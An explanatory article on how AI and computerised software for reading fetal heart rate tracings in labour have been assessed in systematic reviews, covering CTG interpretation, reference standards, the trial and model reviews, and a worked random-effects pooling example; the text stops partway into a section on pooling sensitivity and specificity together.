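# Systematic reviews of AI for reading fetal heart rate tracings in labour: what pooled accuracy figures can and cannot show

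## What is a fetal heart rate tracing, and what is AI asked to do with it?

Cardiotocography (CTG) continuously records a fetus's heart rate and the mother's contractions. Hospitals began using it in the 1960s to find babies who were not getting enough oxygen during labour. Nearly 90% of women in labour in the United States now have this kind of electronic monitoring, according to *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (Mercer, Caughey and colleagues, 2025), the current guideline of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG).

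Midwives and obstetricians read the tracing by eye, and they often disagree about what it shows. Since the 1980s researchers have built software to read it too, at first with fixed rules and more recently with neural networks. Researchers have also tried to combine the results into a single accuracy figure in systematic reviews, which use a planned search to gather all the studies on a question. The meaning of that figure depends on the task the software was given and on what counted as the right answer.

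### How the recording works

Most recordings come from two sensors strapped to the mother's abdomen. A Doppler ultrasound transducer detects the movement of the fetal heart, and the monitor uses this to calculate an approximate heart rate. The second sensor, the tocodynamometer, responds to tension in the abdominal wall. According to *FIGO consensus guidelines on intrapartum fetal monitoring* (Ayres-de-Campos, Spong and Chandraharan, 2015), it reliably shows how often contractions come but not how strong they are or how long they last. (FIGO is the International Federation of Gynecology and Obstetrics.) Once the waters have broken, staff can instead attach a fetal scalp electrode, a small spiral wire that times each heartbeat from its electrical signal. This is more accurate but invasive.

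The external sensor can lose the signal, count each beat twice, count only every other beat, or pick up the mother's pulse instead. Mercer and colleagues cite a study of the pushing stage in which the recorded heart rate rose with contractions 12% of the time on external monitors and 4% on scalp electrodes. A fetal heart more often slows during a contraction while the mother's speeds up, so in roughly 8% of cases (the difference between the two figures) staff may have been watching the mother's heart rate. The data that AI developers use contain errors like these.

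### Why the heart rate carries information about oxygen

Each contraction squeezes the blood vessels in the wall of the uterus, so less blood reaches the placenta. *Fetal Cardiac Function in Early Labour and Intrapartum Outcomes* (2025) reports that this blood flow falls by 60% and fetal oxygen pressure by about a quarter with every contraction. The fall in oxygen triggers the peripheral chemoreflex, which slows the fetal heart and narrows the peripheral blood vessels so that the heart, brain and adrenal glands keep their supply. A healthy fetus at term recovers before the next contraction. According to *Increased variability of fetal heart rate during labour* (2022), problems arise when contractions come too close together or the placenta works poorly.

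The fetus can then make energy without oxygen for a limited time, but this produces lactic acid. According to *Predicting Intrapartum Acidemia* (Varisco, Steyde and colleagues, 2026), the blood becomes abnormally acidic (acidaemia), then the tissues do, and organs may be injured. The injury clinicians most want to prevent is hypoxic-ischaemic encephalopathy (HIE), disturbed brain function in a newborn caused by lack of oxygen and blood flow.

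Physiologists still disagree about which reflex causes which dip in the heart rate, so the rules for reading a tracing rest on partly disputed physiology. Giussani (2016), in *Labouring on decelerations*, lists pressure on the fetal head, blood-pressure reflexes and weakening of the heart muscle among the proposed triggers, but favours the chemoreflex. The FIGO guideline attributes the most common kind of dip to a blood-pressure reflex.

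### The features and the categories

Readers look at a few features of the tracing. The baseline is the average rate over ten minutes, excluding temporary rises and falls, and is normally 110 to 160 beats a minute. Variability is the height of the small irregular oscillations around the baseline, normally about 5 to 25 beats a minute. An acceleration is an abrupt rise of about 15 beats a minute or more that lasts at least 15 seconds. It usually goes with fetal movement and is a good sign.

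A deceleration is a fall in heart rate with the same minimum size and length as an acceleration. Early decelerations are shallow, coincide with the contraction and are harmless. Variable decelerations drop sharply, vary in shape and often reflect a squeezed umbilical cord. Late decelerations fall gradually and reach their lowest point after the contraction peaks, which suggests a shortage of oxygen. A deceleration counts as prolonged after two minutes in the ACOG guideline and after three in FIGO's.

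Guidelines then turn the features into an overall category, usually one of three. FIGO's are normal, suspicious and pathological. ACOG's Category I is normal. Its Category III requires absent variability together with a slow baseline or recurrent late or variable decelerations, or else a smooth, wave-like "sinusoidal" pattern. Category II is everything in between. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence in England, has the most mechanical rule. The reader scores four features by colour:

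| Feature | White | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | Fewer than 5 in 10 minutes | 5 or more in 10 minutes, or a contraction of 2 minutes or longer | None |
| Baseline (beats a minute) | Stable, 110–160 | 100–109, or a rise of 20 or more, or impossible to determine | Below 100 or above 160 |
| Variability (beats a minute) | 5–25 | Below 5 for 30–50 minutes, or above 25 for up to 10 minutes | Below 5 for over 50 minutes, above 25 for over 10 minutes, or sinusoidal |
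| Decelerations | None, early, or variable without concerning characteristics | Variable with concerning characteristics: under 30 minutes if repetitive, over 30 minutes if not | Repetitive variable with concerning characteristics for over 30 minutes; any late; a sudden slow rate or a single fall of 3 minutes or more |

A variable deceleration has "concerning characteristics" if, for example, it lasts over a minute or recovers slowly. A tracing is normal if all four features are rated white, suspicious if one is amber, and pathological if one is red or two are amber.

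The guidelines sometimes classify the same tracing differently. A tracing with a baseline of 165 and no other abnormality has a red feature under the NICE rule, which makes it pathological. FIGO's table has no upper limit on the baseline among its pathological criteria, so the same tracing is only suspicious there, and under ACOG's rules it falls into Category II. The rules also change. In November 2025 NICE made late decelerations a red feature regardless of how long they have gone on, because of their link with oxygen shortage. NICE's *Update information* (2022), the running log of a guideline first issued that year, lists the change. Software built to match the older categories would now misclassify some tracings.

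### How far clinicians agree

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. *Reliability and agreement in intrapartum fetal heart rate monitoring interpretation* (Engelhart, Brurberg and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 49 articles in which 577 readers assessed 6,315 tracings. Readers agreed more with their own earlier readings than with each other, and more on single features than on the overall category. The preprint of the same review, *Reliability and agreement in interpreting intrapartum foetal heart rate monitoring*, reported a pooled kappa of 0.45 for FIGO categories (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.56). The journal version gives a narrative synthesis instead. Because the studies differed greatly in quality and in how they measured agreement, 0.45 is best treated as a rough estimate.

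Percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Lukhele, Mulaudzi and Gundo (2025), in *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals*, report an experiment by Santo and colleagues with 27 clinicians and 151 tracings:

| Guideline | Agreement on category | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| FIGO | 64% | 0.37 |
| ACOG | 73% | 0.15 |
| NICE | 55% | 0.33 |

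Readers agreed with each other most often when they used ACOG's categories, but kappa was lowest for those categories. The two ACOG figures imply that readers would have agreed on about 68% of tracings by chance, presumably because so many fall in Category II. The same calculation gives 43% for FIGO.

Trained readers still disagree when they have time to think. In *Interobserver agreement among midwives in cardiotocography interpretation using the 2015 FIGO guidelines*, Neri, Ramirez Zegarra and colleagues (2025) gave six midwives the last hour of 100 tracings, all from caesarean or instrumental births. The midwives had the guideline in front of them and no time limit, and their kappa was 0.35. They agreed most on which tracings were normal (0.50) and least on which were suspicious (0.25). The three junior midwives reached 0.55 and the three senior ones 0.18, perhaps because the juniors followed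 the written rules more closely.

Neri and colleagues also found a kappa of only 0.20 for variability, lower than for the overall category and contrary to the pattern in Engelhart's review. Rovas, Minkauskiene and colleagues (2025), in *Interobserver agreement*, did find that pattern, with six clinicians and 84 tracings. The pattern seems to hold in general, but not for every feature.

### Three jobs that share the name "AI interpretation"

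One job is to mark features on the tracing, such as the baseline and the start and type of each deceleration. In *Comparison of a Novel Computerized Analysis Program and Visual Interpretation of Cardiotocography* (2014), a program and eight obstetricians analysed 62 tracings. The program found 142 accelerations, the same as the obstetricians' average, and 55 late decelerations, compared with their 48. Matching totals do not prove that they marked the same events, so event-by-event agreement is a stricter test. *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2021), by O'Sullivan, Considine and colleagues, reports this agreement in early results for SisPorto, a commercial system, as 87% for contractions, 71% for accelerations and 68% for decelerations. Machine learning can also do this job, and *A machine learning pipeline to classify foetal heart rate deceleration*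 (2023) uses it to sort decelerations by type.

Another task is to give a tracing the same category an expert would. O'Sullivan and colleagues list a model that did this with 93% accuracy on 2,126 hand-labelled recordings. That figure measures agreement with the people who labelled the recordings, so if they missed a sick baby, a model that also missed it was counted as correct.

The remaining task is to predict the baby's condition at birth, which can be checked against the baby's actual condition. The largest example in the same paper is a neural network trained on more than 35,000 births. In a retrospective analysis, it identified 50% of the babies with acidaemia or severe complications, compared with 31% under the care they actually received. The false alarm rate was 14% for the network and 15% for actual care.

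Doing one of these jobs well does not mean doing another well. In CTU-UHB, a public collection of 552 Czech recordings cited by more than 150 papers, only 44 babies had a cord blood pH below 7.05, a common cut-off for acidaemia. Three experts labelled 115 of the tracings pathological and another 275 suspect, so a program that copied them perfectly would call at least 71 tracings pathological in babies at or above that cut-off. Conversely, Mercer and colleagues cite a small case-control study in which only 12% of the acidaemic babies had a Category III tracing.

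### Kinds of software

"Computerised CTG" covers any software that analyses the tracing. The oldest kind is rule-based software, which measures the familiar features and applies written criteria to them. The British system INFANT has more than 400 such rules and uses neural networks to help extract the features. SisPorto issues graded alerts that follow FIGO's criteria. Both systems have been tested in randomised trials.

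A second kind of software learns from past births how much weight to give each measured feature. People still choose the features, but they can choose ones that a reader could not see, such as decelerative capacity, which averages how the heart rate slows across the whole recording.

In deep learning, a many-layered neural network finds its own features in the signal, and these may have no clear physiological meaning. The signal is seldom raw, because recordings are noisy and most developers first clean them or fill the gaps, as Lovers, Daumer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Advancements in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*.

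The type of software does not determine its task. For example, a deep network can be trained to copy experts' readings, and a simple set of rules can be designed to predict acidaemia.

### What counts as the right answer

The measurement or judgement against which a study scores a test is its reference standard. Four are common in this field.

Cord pH measures how acidic the baby's blood is at birth, and a lower number means more acid. The measurement is objective, but studies set the cut-off anywhere from 7.20 to 7.00. Between 7% and 9% of newborns fall below 7.20, while usually about 1% or fewer fall below 7.00. Blood from the umbilical vein can look much healthier than blood from the artery when the cord has been squeezed shortly before birth, so it matters which vessel was sampled. Some studies add the base deficit, which helps to distinguish a build-up of lactic acid from a brief build-up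 of carbon dioxide. A low pH is a sign of oxygen shortage, not of injury, and many babies with a mildly low value come to no harm.

The Apgar score is a rating from 0 to 10 that staff give a baby one and five minutes after birth, based on heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour. It describes how the baby looks and responds, whatever the cause. O'Sullivan and colleagues note that it was not designed to measure oxygen shortage at birth.

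HIE is much closer to what parents and clinicians care about, but it is rare. It affects 1 to 3 babies per 1,000 births in rich countries, so even at the higher rate a researcher needs more than 30,000 deliveries to collect 100 cases. Some babies with HIE also have tracings in which readers find no sign of oxygen shortage during labour, so even a perfect reader would miss them.

Expert opinion measures what a trained reader sees. Its advantage is that an expert can label the ten minutes in which something went wrong, whereas a pH value gives one label to hours of recording, most of which may have been normal. The drawbacks are that readers disagree with each other and, as Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues describe, tend to judge a tracing more abnormal when they know that the baby did badly.

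### The basic measures

Suppose that a program reads 100 tracings and that cord blood later shows acidaemia in 20 of the babies. The numbers here are invented.

| | Acidaemia | No acidaemia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of affected babies whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected babies whom it leaves unflagged. If a test flags 14 of 20 affected babies and leaves 64 of 80 unaffected babies unflagged, its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 80%. The chance that a flagged baby is affected is a different figure (here 14 of 30), which depends on how common the condition is.

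Most models give each baby a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging a baby. A lower threshold catches more affected babies but also flags more unaffected ones, so each threshold gives a different table. The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model scores a random affected baby higher than a random unaffected one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the table were the only information available, we could calculate the AUC by comparing each affected baby with each unaffected one, which gives 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. The program flagged only the affected baby in 14 × 64 = 896 pairs and treated both babies alike in 608, which count as half. The AUC would therefore be (896 + 304) / 1,600 = 0.75.

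For kappa, read the rows and columns as two clinicians who each call a tracing abnormal or normal. They agree on 14 + 64 = 78 tracings out of 100. One calls 30% abnormal and the other 20%, so by chance they would both say "abnormal" on 6% of tracings and both say "normal" on 56%, which makes 62%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (0.78 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.42

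That is close to the pooled figure for human readers in the Engelhart preprint.

Agreement between clinicians does not show that their readings are accurate. In an online experiment, *Large-scale analysis of interobserver agreement and reliability in cardiotocography interpretation during labor* (Ben M'Barek, Ben M'Barek and colleagues, 2024), 120 clinicians viewed tracings from the Czech collection, half of them from babies with a pH below 7.15, and tried to identify those babies. They were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and years of experience made no significant difference. Specificity was 63%. The paper gives an overall sensitivity of 58%, but its figures for the three professions range from 50% to 56%, so the true value must be lower, at around 53%.

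Kappa in the same experiment was 0.63, much higher than in other studies, but it was calculated from each profession's majority answer, which hides differences between individuals. The clinicians' accuracy also depended on how sick the baby was. They were right 80% of the time when the pH was below 6.98, and 44% of the time when it was between 7.05 and 7.13, just under the cut-off.

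## Which systematic reviews exist, and what did they find?

Some reviews of computerised CTG cover randomised trials, in which midwives and doctors had a program to help them with some women but not others. Others cover tests of models on stored recordings, which did not affect anyone's care. None of the main reviews gives a pooled sensitivity and specificity for AI reading of tracings in labour, though several give figures that a reader could mistake for these.

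Balayla and Shrem (2019), in *Use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the interpretation of intrapartum fetal heart rate*, come closest to covering both kinds of research. They searched medical databases up to the end of October 2018, found 201 records and kept nine studies. Six were cohort studies comparing a program's readings with those of experts. The other three were randomised trials, which the reviewers used to check whether babies did better when staff had the software.

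For agreement between programs and experts, they calculated a weighted mean kappa of 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.66), which they call moderate at best. In a preprint, Engelhart and colleagues put agreement between human readers at 0.45 for FIGO categories, with an interval wholly inside the 0.32 to 0.66 range. Programs therefore seem to agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different readers and tracings.

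A kappa of 0.49 does not show how often the software is right. In an invented example, an expert and a program read the same 100 tracings and each call 40 abnormal. They agree on 28 of those, so each flags 12 that the other passed as normal, and both pass the remaining 48. Kappa is then 0.50. Ten of the babies have acidaemia. If all ten are among the 12 that only the program flagged, the program's sensitivity is 100% and the expert's is zero. If all ten are among the 12 that only the expert flagged, the sensitivities are reversed. Kappa is the same in both cases because the calculation doesn't use the babies' condition.

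Balayla and Shrem pooled relative risks for outcomes. A relative risk is the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other, so 1 means no difference. Across 55,064 participants, the software made no difference to acidosis, low Apgar scores, seizures, admissions to intensive care, deaths or how the babies were born. These results depend on what staff did with the software's warnings as well as on how good the warnings were. Neither the relative risks nor the agreement figures that Balayla and Shrem pooled can be converted into sensitivity or specificity.

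*Intrapartum cardiotocography with and without computer analysis* (Campanile, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2018) covers three trials, with 720 women in Bulgaria, 7,730 in the United Kingdom, and 46,614 in INFANT, the British and Irish trial of the software of the same name. These add up to the same total of 55,064, so INFANT supplied about 85% of the participants.

The word "AI" in the title of Balayla and Shrem's review may also mislead readers who expect neural networks, because none of the three trials used a deep network trained on the outcomes of past births. The Bulgarian program scored three features of the tracing from 0 to 6 and added the scores. The other two trials used the rule-based systems SisPorto and INFANT.

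### Reviews of the trials

The earliest of these reviews is *Monitoring a baby's heart rate during labour with and without a computerised decision aid* (2015), from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. Lutomski and colleagues looked for trials of expert systems, programs that match a tracing against a store of expert knowledge. They found two trials and judged both to be at low risk of bias, but only one, with 220 women, had measured any of the outcomes they were interested in.

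The relative risk of acidaemia in that trial was 0.50, with an interval from 0.09 to 2.67, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 90% to more than a doubling. For HIE the relative risk was 0.33, with an interval from 0.01 to 8.09. The usual formula gives those numbers when there is one case in the comparison group and none in an equally large software group, so the apparent two-thirds reduction probably reflects a single case. Lutomski and colleagues made no recommendation for practice and asked for larger trials.

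Campanile and colleagues searched in May 2018, when larger trials existed. Their main outcome was metabolic acidosis, defined as a cord pH below 7.05 with a base deficit above 12 mmol/L. They judged the overall risk of bias low, although none of the trials was double-blind. The pooled relative risk was 0.72, with an interval from 0.37 to 1.40.

The pooled relative risk of 0.72 looks odd beside the raw counts. Across the three trials, 169 babies in the software groups and 169 in the comparison groups had metabolic acidosis, out of about 27,500 babies in each. Treating the trials as one would give a relative risk of 1.00. The reviewers instead used a random-effects method, which assumes that the true effect differs from trial to trial. When trials disagree, this method gives small ones far more weight than their size alone would.

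These trials disagreed. In the Bulgarian trial, 5 babies had acidosis with the software and 16 without it, compared with 148 and 131 in INFANT. I², the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain, was 74%. In a recalculation from the published counts, INFANT has only about 44% of the weight, although it had 85% of the women, and the Bulgarian trial has about 23%, with little more than 1% of the women. INFANT therefore affects the pooled figure for this outcome much less than its size suggests, although Campanile and colleagues write that it "drives the statistics". Without the Bulgarian trial's 21 cases, the pooled figure would be considerably closer to 1.

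The results for rarer outcomes are also inconclusive. The software groups had 28 cases of HIE and the comparison groups had 34, a relative risk of 0.82 (interval 0.49 to 1.35). Even 55,000 births are too few to show whether software prevents an injury this uncommon. The trials give no good evidence of a benefit, but they do not rule out a modest one.

*Effectiveness of intrapartum fetal surveillance to improve maternal and neonatal outcomes* (Al Wattar, Honess and colleagues, 2021) included the same three trials in a network meta-analysis, which links trials through the monitoring methods they share. If one trial compares A with B and another compares B with C, the analysis can estimate how A compares with C. The network contained 33 trials with roughly 120,000 women and covered ten ways of monitoring a baby in labour, from a hand-held stethoscope to CTG combined with blood samples from the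 baby's scalp.

None of the ten methods lowered the risk of acidaemia, a low Apgar score, admission to a neonatal unit or death. But women who had computerised CTG with scalp blood sampling were 21% more likely to have an emergency caesarean than women whose midwives listened to the heartbeat at intervals (uncertainty interval 4% to 42%). Ordinary CTG without blood sampling raised the risk of an emergency caesarean by about as much, so the increase seems to be linked to continuous monitoring in general rather than to the software.

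Al Wattar and colleagues rated the quality of the trials as moderate overall, with the worst problems in those from before 2000. The three computerised CTG trials all date from 2016 or 2017, so they are not among these older trials. Some results for caesareans in the network were inconsistent, meaning that direct and indirect comparisons of the same methods produced different estimates. The inconsistency came from comparisons of other technologies, such as fetal pulse oximetry.

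Three reviews reached the same conclusion about babies' outcomes from the same three trials. Their agreement shows that the result holds under different statistical methods. Counting the reviews as separate confirmations would overstate how much is known, because they add no new data.

### Reviews of models tested on stored recordings

The second group of reviews covers many more papers but far less clinical evidence. Al-yousif, Jaenul and colleagues (2021), in *A systematic review of automated pre-processing, feature extraction and classification of cardiotocography*, screened 372 articles and kept 50, excluding papers that were not in English or that relied on manual analysis. Of the 50, twenty proposed a method, seven described a complete system, twenty evaluated or compared methods, and three were themselves reviews.

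Not all of the 50 papers therefore test accuracy, and they cover monitoring in pregnancy as well as in labour. The review is useful mainly as an overview of techniques, which range from decision trees and fuzzy scoring to support vector machines (algorithms that find the boundary best separating two groups). Readers will need the original papers to find out how well any of these techniques works.

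In the preprint *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence of intrapartum cardiotocography*, Salih, Warty and colleagues (2023) went further and extracted the results. They found 38 studies, all of which tested AI on recordings rather than using it in patient care. They judged the studies too varied and the risk of bias too high for a meta-analysis, but still calculated each technique's mean performance separately for the two public data sets that most developers had used. These were the Czech CTU-UHB collection and a set of hand-labelled recordings in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, run by the University of California, Irvine.

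| Technique | Mean accuracy, UCI recordings | Mean accuracy, Czech recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| Neural network | 93.8% | 87.8% |
| Support vector machine | 93.7% | 84.2% |
| Decision tree | 88.8% | 80.7% |

These figures look more like pooled accuracy than any others in this literature, but they are simple averages, so a model tested on a handful of babies counts as much as one tested on hundreds. The random forest figure for the Czech recordings is the mean of two results, 98% and 81%, too few to give much support to the reviewers' suggestion that random forests may be the best technique. Results for the neural networks tested on the UCI recordings ranged from 75% to 99.9%.

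Every technique also did better on the UCI recordings than on the Czech ones. The most likely reason is that the two collections define the correct answer differently. The UCI labels are categories that experts assigned by looking at the same features that the models receive. The Czech collection includes the baby's cord pH, which is harder to predict from a tracing.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, and a high figure means little without the sensitivity. Only 44 of the 552 Czech babies had a pH below 7.05, so a program that called every baby healthy would be right 92% of the time at that cut-off while missing all 44. That 92% is higher than every average in the right-hand column, though the comparison is not exact because many developers chose other cut-offs or rebalanced the data.

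Salih and colleagues assessed the quality of the 38 studies with a modified Downs and Black checklist, which scores each study out of 10. Nine scored above 7. The reviewers acknowledge that the checklist was meant for clinical studies, and it covers few of the ways a machine-learning test can go wrong. They concluded that the models are promising but that it is too early to judge their value in a clinic. Their search ended in June 2020, more than three years before the preprint appeared, so the review does not cover most of the recent work on deep learning.

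The review by Varisco and colleagues is more up to date. It is a narrative review, in which the reviewers describe and interpret studies without combining their results, but they searched Embase and PubMed systematically and summarise 30 studies. They cover guidelines, single features of the heart rate, signals from the fetal electrocardiogram and machine learning. They report that guidelines often place a tracing in the middle category, where clinicians rely on experience to decide what to do. They also report that various features of the heart rate distinguish babies with acidaemia from healthy ones, and that models combining several features predict acidaemia better than single features do.

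Salih and colleagues view machine learning favourably, perhaps partly because they set out to highlight recent studies with large data sets. Much of the literature they describe consists of small, weak studies, and readers should not assume that the better results apply to those.

Varisco and colleagues also explain why the studies are hard to compare. They use "acidemia" for conditions that the original papers call asphyxia, respiratory acidaemia, metabolic acidaemia or metabolic acidosis. About 14 in 10,000 newborns meet the strictest common definition, a pH below 7.0 with a base deficit of at least 12 mmol/L. Some developers instead choose a pH threshold of 7.15, which has limited relevance in clinical practice, because it gives their model more positive cases to learn from.

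The table sets out how far each search reached and what the reviewers did with the results.

| Review | Search | Included | What the reviewers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | To October 2014 | 2 trials, 1 with usable data | Nothing: relative risks from a single trial |
| Campanile and colleagues | To May 2018 | 3 trials | Relative risks |
| Balayla and Shrem | To October 2018 | 3 trials, 6 cohort studies | Relative risks; kappa |
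| Al Wattar and colleagues | To June 2020 | 33 trials, 3 of them on computerised CTG | Relative risks, in a network |
| Al-yousif and colleagues | Papers from 2013 to March 2018 | 50 papers | Nothing: papers sorted by type |
| Salih and colleagues | June 2005 to June 2020 | 38 studies | Simple averages of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity |
| Varisco and colleagues | Embase and PubMed; review published January 2026 | 30 studies | Nothing: narrative summary |

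### Why reviewers have not pooled accuracy for labour

A non-exhaustive search in December 2026 found no meta-analysis that pools the sensitivity and specificity of AI for reading tracings in labour. *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (Zhang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) covers models that predict preterm birth, small babies and stillbirth from routine clinical data rather than from tracings in labour.

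The closest review to this topic is *Prediction Models for Intrauterine Growth Restriction Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023), a meta-analysis of models that detect fetuses that are growing too slowly. Its six studies that used fetal heart rate from cardiotocography (CTG) had a pooled sensitivity of 86% (interval 80% to 90%) and a pooled specificity of 89% (85% to 92%).

It would be a mistake to apply these figures to labour, because slow growth develops over weeks of pregnancy, while a baby in labour can run short of oxygen within minutes. Restricted growth was also far more common in these studies than in an ordinary group of pregnancies. The meta-analysis's pooled sensitivity of 84%, specificity of 87% and positive predictive value of 78% imply that about a third of the fetuses had it. Those three figures cover all ten studies, including four that used biological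 measurements instead of the heart rate.

In the same meta-analysis, the reviewers had to leave out ten further studies because they could not extract exact numbers from them. To pool sensitivity and specificity, reviewers need four counts from every study: affected babies flagged, affected babies missed, unaffected babies flagged and unaffected babies not flagged. Developers of CTG models often publish only the overall accuracy. In the results that Salih and colleagues collected, both sensitivity and specificity were available for 15 of 31 models for the UCI recordings and 13 of 17 for the Czech recordings. If developers are more willing to publish these figures when they look good, pooling the available ones would give too favourable a result.

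Even a fully reported result may not fit a pooled accuracy calculation. In 20 of the 38 studies, the model sorted tracings into three categories, so its sensitivity depends on whether a "suspect" tracing counts as an alarm. Reviewers who decided this differently would get different pooled figures from the same papers.

The standard pooling methods also treat each study as a separate sample of patients, but 28 of the 38 studies used one of the two public collections. Ten models tested on the Czech recordings, for example, all use data from the same 552 births. Pooling their results as if they came from ten hospitals would make the interval around the combined estimate much narrower than it should be.

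Many reviewers also asked a question too broad to answer with one pooled figure. In *Fetal-maternal monitoring in the age of artificial intelligence and computer-aided decision support*, an editorial, Georgieva, Abry and colleagues (2022) describe a review by Ribeiro and colleagues of 270 articles on non-linear measures of the heart rate, which capture how complex or irregular its pattern is. Some articles aimed to detect oxygen shortage, others to estimate fetal maturity or find restricted growth. Averaging results across those aims would be meaningless, and the editorial recommends narrower questions so that a meta-analysis becomes possible.

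Another approach is to retest the methods on the same babies instead of combining published figures. Castro and colleagues, whose work the editorial also summarises, did this for spectral bands, which show how much of the variation in the heart rate comes from slow rhythms and how much from fast ones. They reviewed 25 studies of these bands, then applied the published bands to the last half hour of labour in 246 fetuses from an open database, using four pH cut-offs from 7.05 to 7.20.

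The low-frequency bands performed best, and the highest AUC was 0.77, for a pH of 7.05 or less. All the bands were tested on the same recordings with the same cut-offs, so differences between hospitals or definitions cannot explain why some performed better than others. The interval around the highest AUC ran from 0.61 (little better than chance) to 0.93 (excellent), presumably because so few of the 246 babies had a pH that low.

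A shared test of this kind for whole AI systems would need a much larger set of births and an agreed definition of the right answer. *Computerized cardiotocography analysis during labor* calls for such common standards, so that developers can compare their systems on past births before hospitals use them. Georgieva and colleagues say that millions of tracings are needed, because the injuries that matter are rare and have several causes, and that no single hospital, company or research team has that many.

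## How is a pooled accuracy figure calculated?

Pooling starts with the four counts in each study's two-by-two table: true positives (TP, affected babies flagged), false negatives (FN, affected babies missed), false positives (FP, unaffected babies flagged) and true negatives (TN, unaffected babies not flagged).

The standard methods give more weight to studies with more information, and they also estimate how much the true accuracy varies from place to place. If reviewers added up the counts from all the studies, the largest study would dominate and the total would hide any disagreement between studies. A plain average of the percentages would ignore the size of the studies.

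### From percentages to logits

Percentages are awkward to pool because they stop at 0 and 100. If a study reports a sensitivity of 97%, the true value can be far below that but only slightly above it. Statisticians therefore convert each percentage to a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit of 50% is 0, of 75% is 1.10, of 90% is 2.20 and of 99% is 4.60. Logits have no upper or lower limit, and chance errors are more symmetrical around them than around percentages. For sensitivity, the logit is ln(TP / FN). Its variance, which measures how far chance could have moved it, is roughly 1/TP + 1/FN.

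If a program flags 14 of 20 affected babies, the logit of its sensitivity is ln(14/6) = 0.85, with a variance of 1/14 + 1/6 = 0.24. The 95% confidence interval is 0.85 ± 1.96 × √0.24, or −0.11 to 1.80. Converting each limit x back to a percentage with eˣ / (1 + eˣ) gives 47% to 86%, so one study of this size leaves the program's true sensitivity very uncertain.

### A worked example with four studies

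The numbers in this example are invented, and it deals with sensitivity alone.

| Study | Affected babies flagged | Sensitivity | Logit (y) | Variance (v) | First weight (w = 1/v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 90% | 2.197 | 0.222 | 4.5 |
| B | 30 of 50 | 60% | 0.405 | 0.083 | 12.0 |
| C | 70 of 100 | 70% | 0.847 | 0.048 | 21.0 |
| D | 16 of 20 | 80% | 1.386 | 0.313 | 3.2 |

The calculation uses the DerSimonian–Laird method, which Takwoingi, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Performance of methods for meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy with few studies*, describe as the simplest and most common random-effects method. It begins with a weighted average of the logits:

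Σwy / Σw = 36.98 / 40.7 = 0.909, or 71%

That would be a good estimate if the true sensitivity were the same in all four studies. To check this, reviewers calculate Q, the weighted sum of the squared distances from the average:

Q = Σw(y − 0.909)² = 7.47 + 3.04 + 0.08 + 0.73 = 11.32

If only chance separated the studies, Q would be about 3 on average, one less than the number of studies (k). The excess gives an estimate of τ², the variance of the true logits between studies:

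τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw) = (11.32 − 3) / (40.7 − 15.12) = 0.325

The standard deviation, τ, is 0.57. Reviewers then add τ² to each study's own variance, v, and weight the studies again by 1 / (v + τ²). The new weights are 1.83, 2.45, 2.68 and 1.57, which total 8.52. The pooled logit is 9.45 / 8.52 = 1.109, which converts to a sensitivity of 75%. Its standard error is 1 / √8.52 = 0.343, so the confidence interval is 1.109 ± 1.96 × 0.343, or 61% to 86% when converted to sensitivity.

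Under the second weighting, Study C's share of the total weight fell from 52% to 31%, while the share of Study D, which had only 20 affected babies, rose from 8% to 18%. White, Phua and colleagues (2024) explain in *Heterogeneity in Systematic Reviews of Medical Imaging Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies* that when results differ a lot, the pooled figure moves towards the plain average. Here, the plain average is also 75%.

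### Why the prediction interval is wider

The confidence interval shows where the average sensitivity across hospitals like these probably lies. With enough studies it would become very narrow, even if the program worked well in some hospitals and badly in others. The prediction interval shows where the true sensitivity in one new, similar hospital probably lies, so it has to include the variation between hospitals:

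pooled logit ± t × √(τ² + SE²) = 1.109 ± 4.30 × √(0.325 + 0.117) = 1.109 ± 2.86

The prediction interval runs from −1.75 to 3.97 on the logit scale, or 15% to 98%. Because τ can be estimated only roughly from four studies, the multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96. It is taken from the t distribution with two degrees of freedom (k − 2).

Most of the extra width comes from having so few studies. If reviewers knew the average and τ exactly, they would expect 95% of hospitals to fall between 50% and 90%. Allowing for uncertainty about the average widens this range only slightly, to between 45% and 92%. Allowing for uncertainty about τ as well widens it to between 15% and 98%. The lower limit therefore means that four studies are too few to rule out a hospital where the program misses 85% of affected babies. It is not evidence that such a hospital exists.

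A hospital deciding whether to use the program needs the prediction interval, because it wants to know how the program will perform on its own labour ward. It could easily mistake the confidence interval, 61% to 86%, for the range of results to expect, but two of the four studies, at 60% and 90%, lie outside it. Even the prediction interval applies only if the hospital resembles those in the studies.

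### Pooling sensitivity and specificity together

The example left out specificity, which depends on the same alarm threshold as sensitivity. Two hospitals might use the same program with different thresholds. At the first, a low threshold means the program flags 92% of affected babies (its sensitivity) but leaves only 62% of unaffected babies unflagged (its specificity). At the second, a high threshold gives a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 92%.

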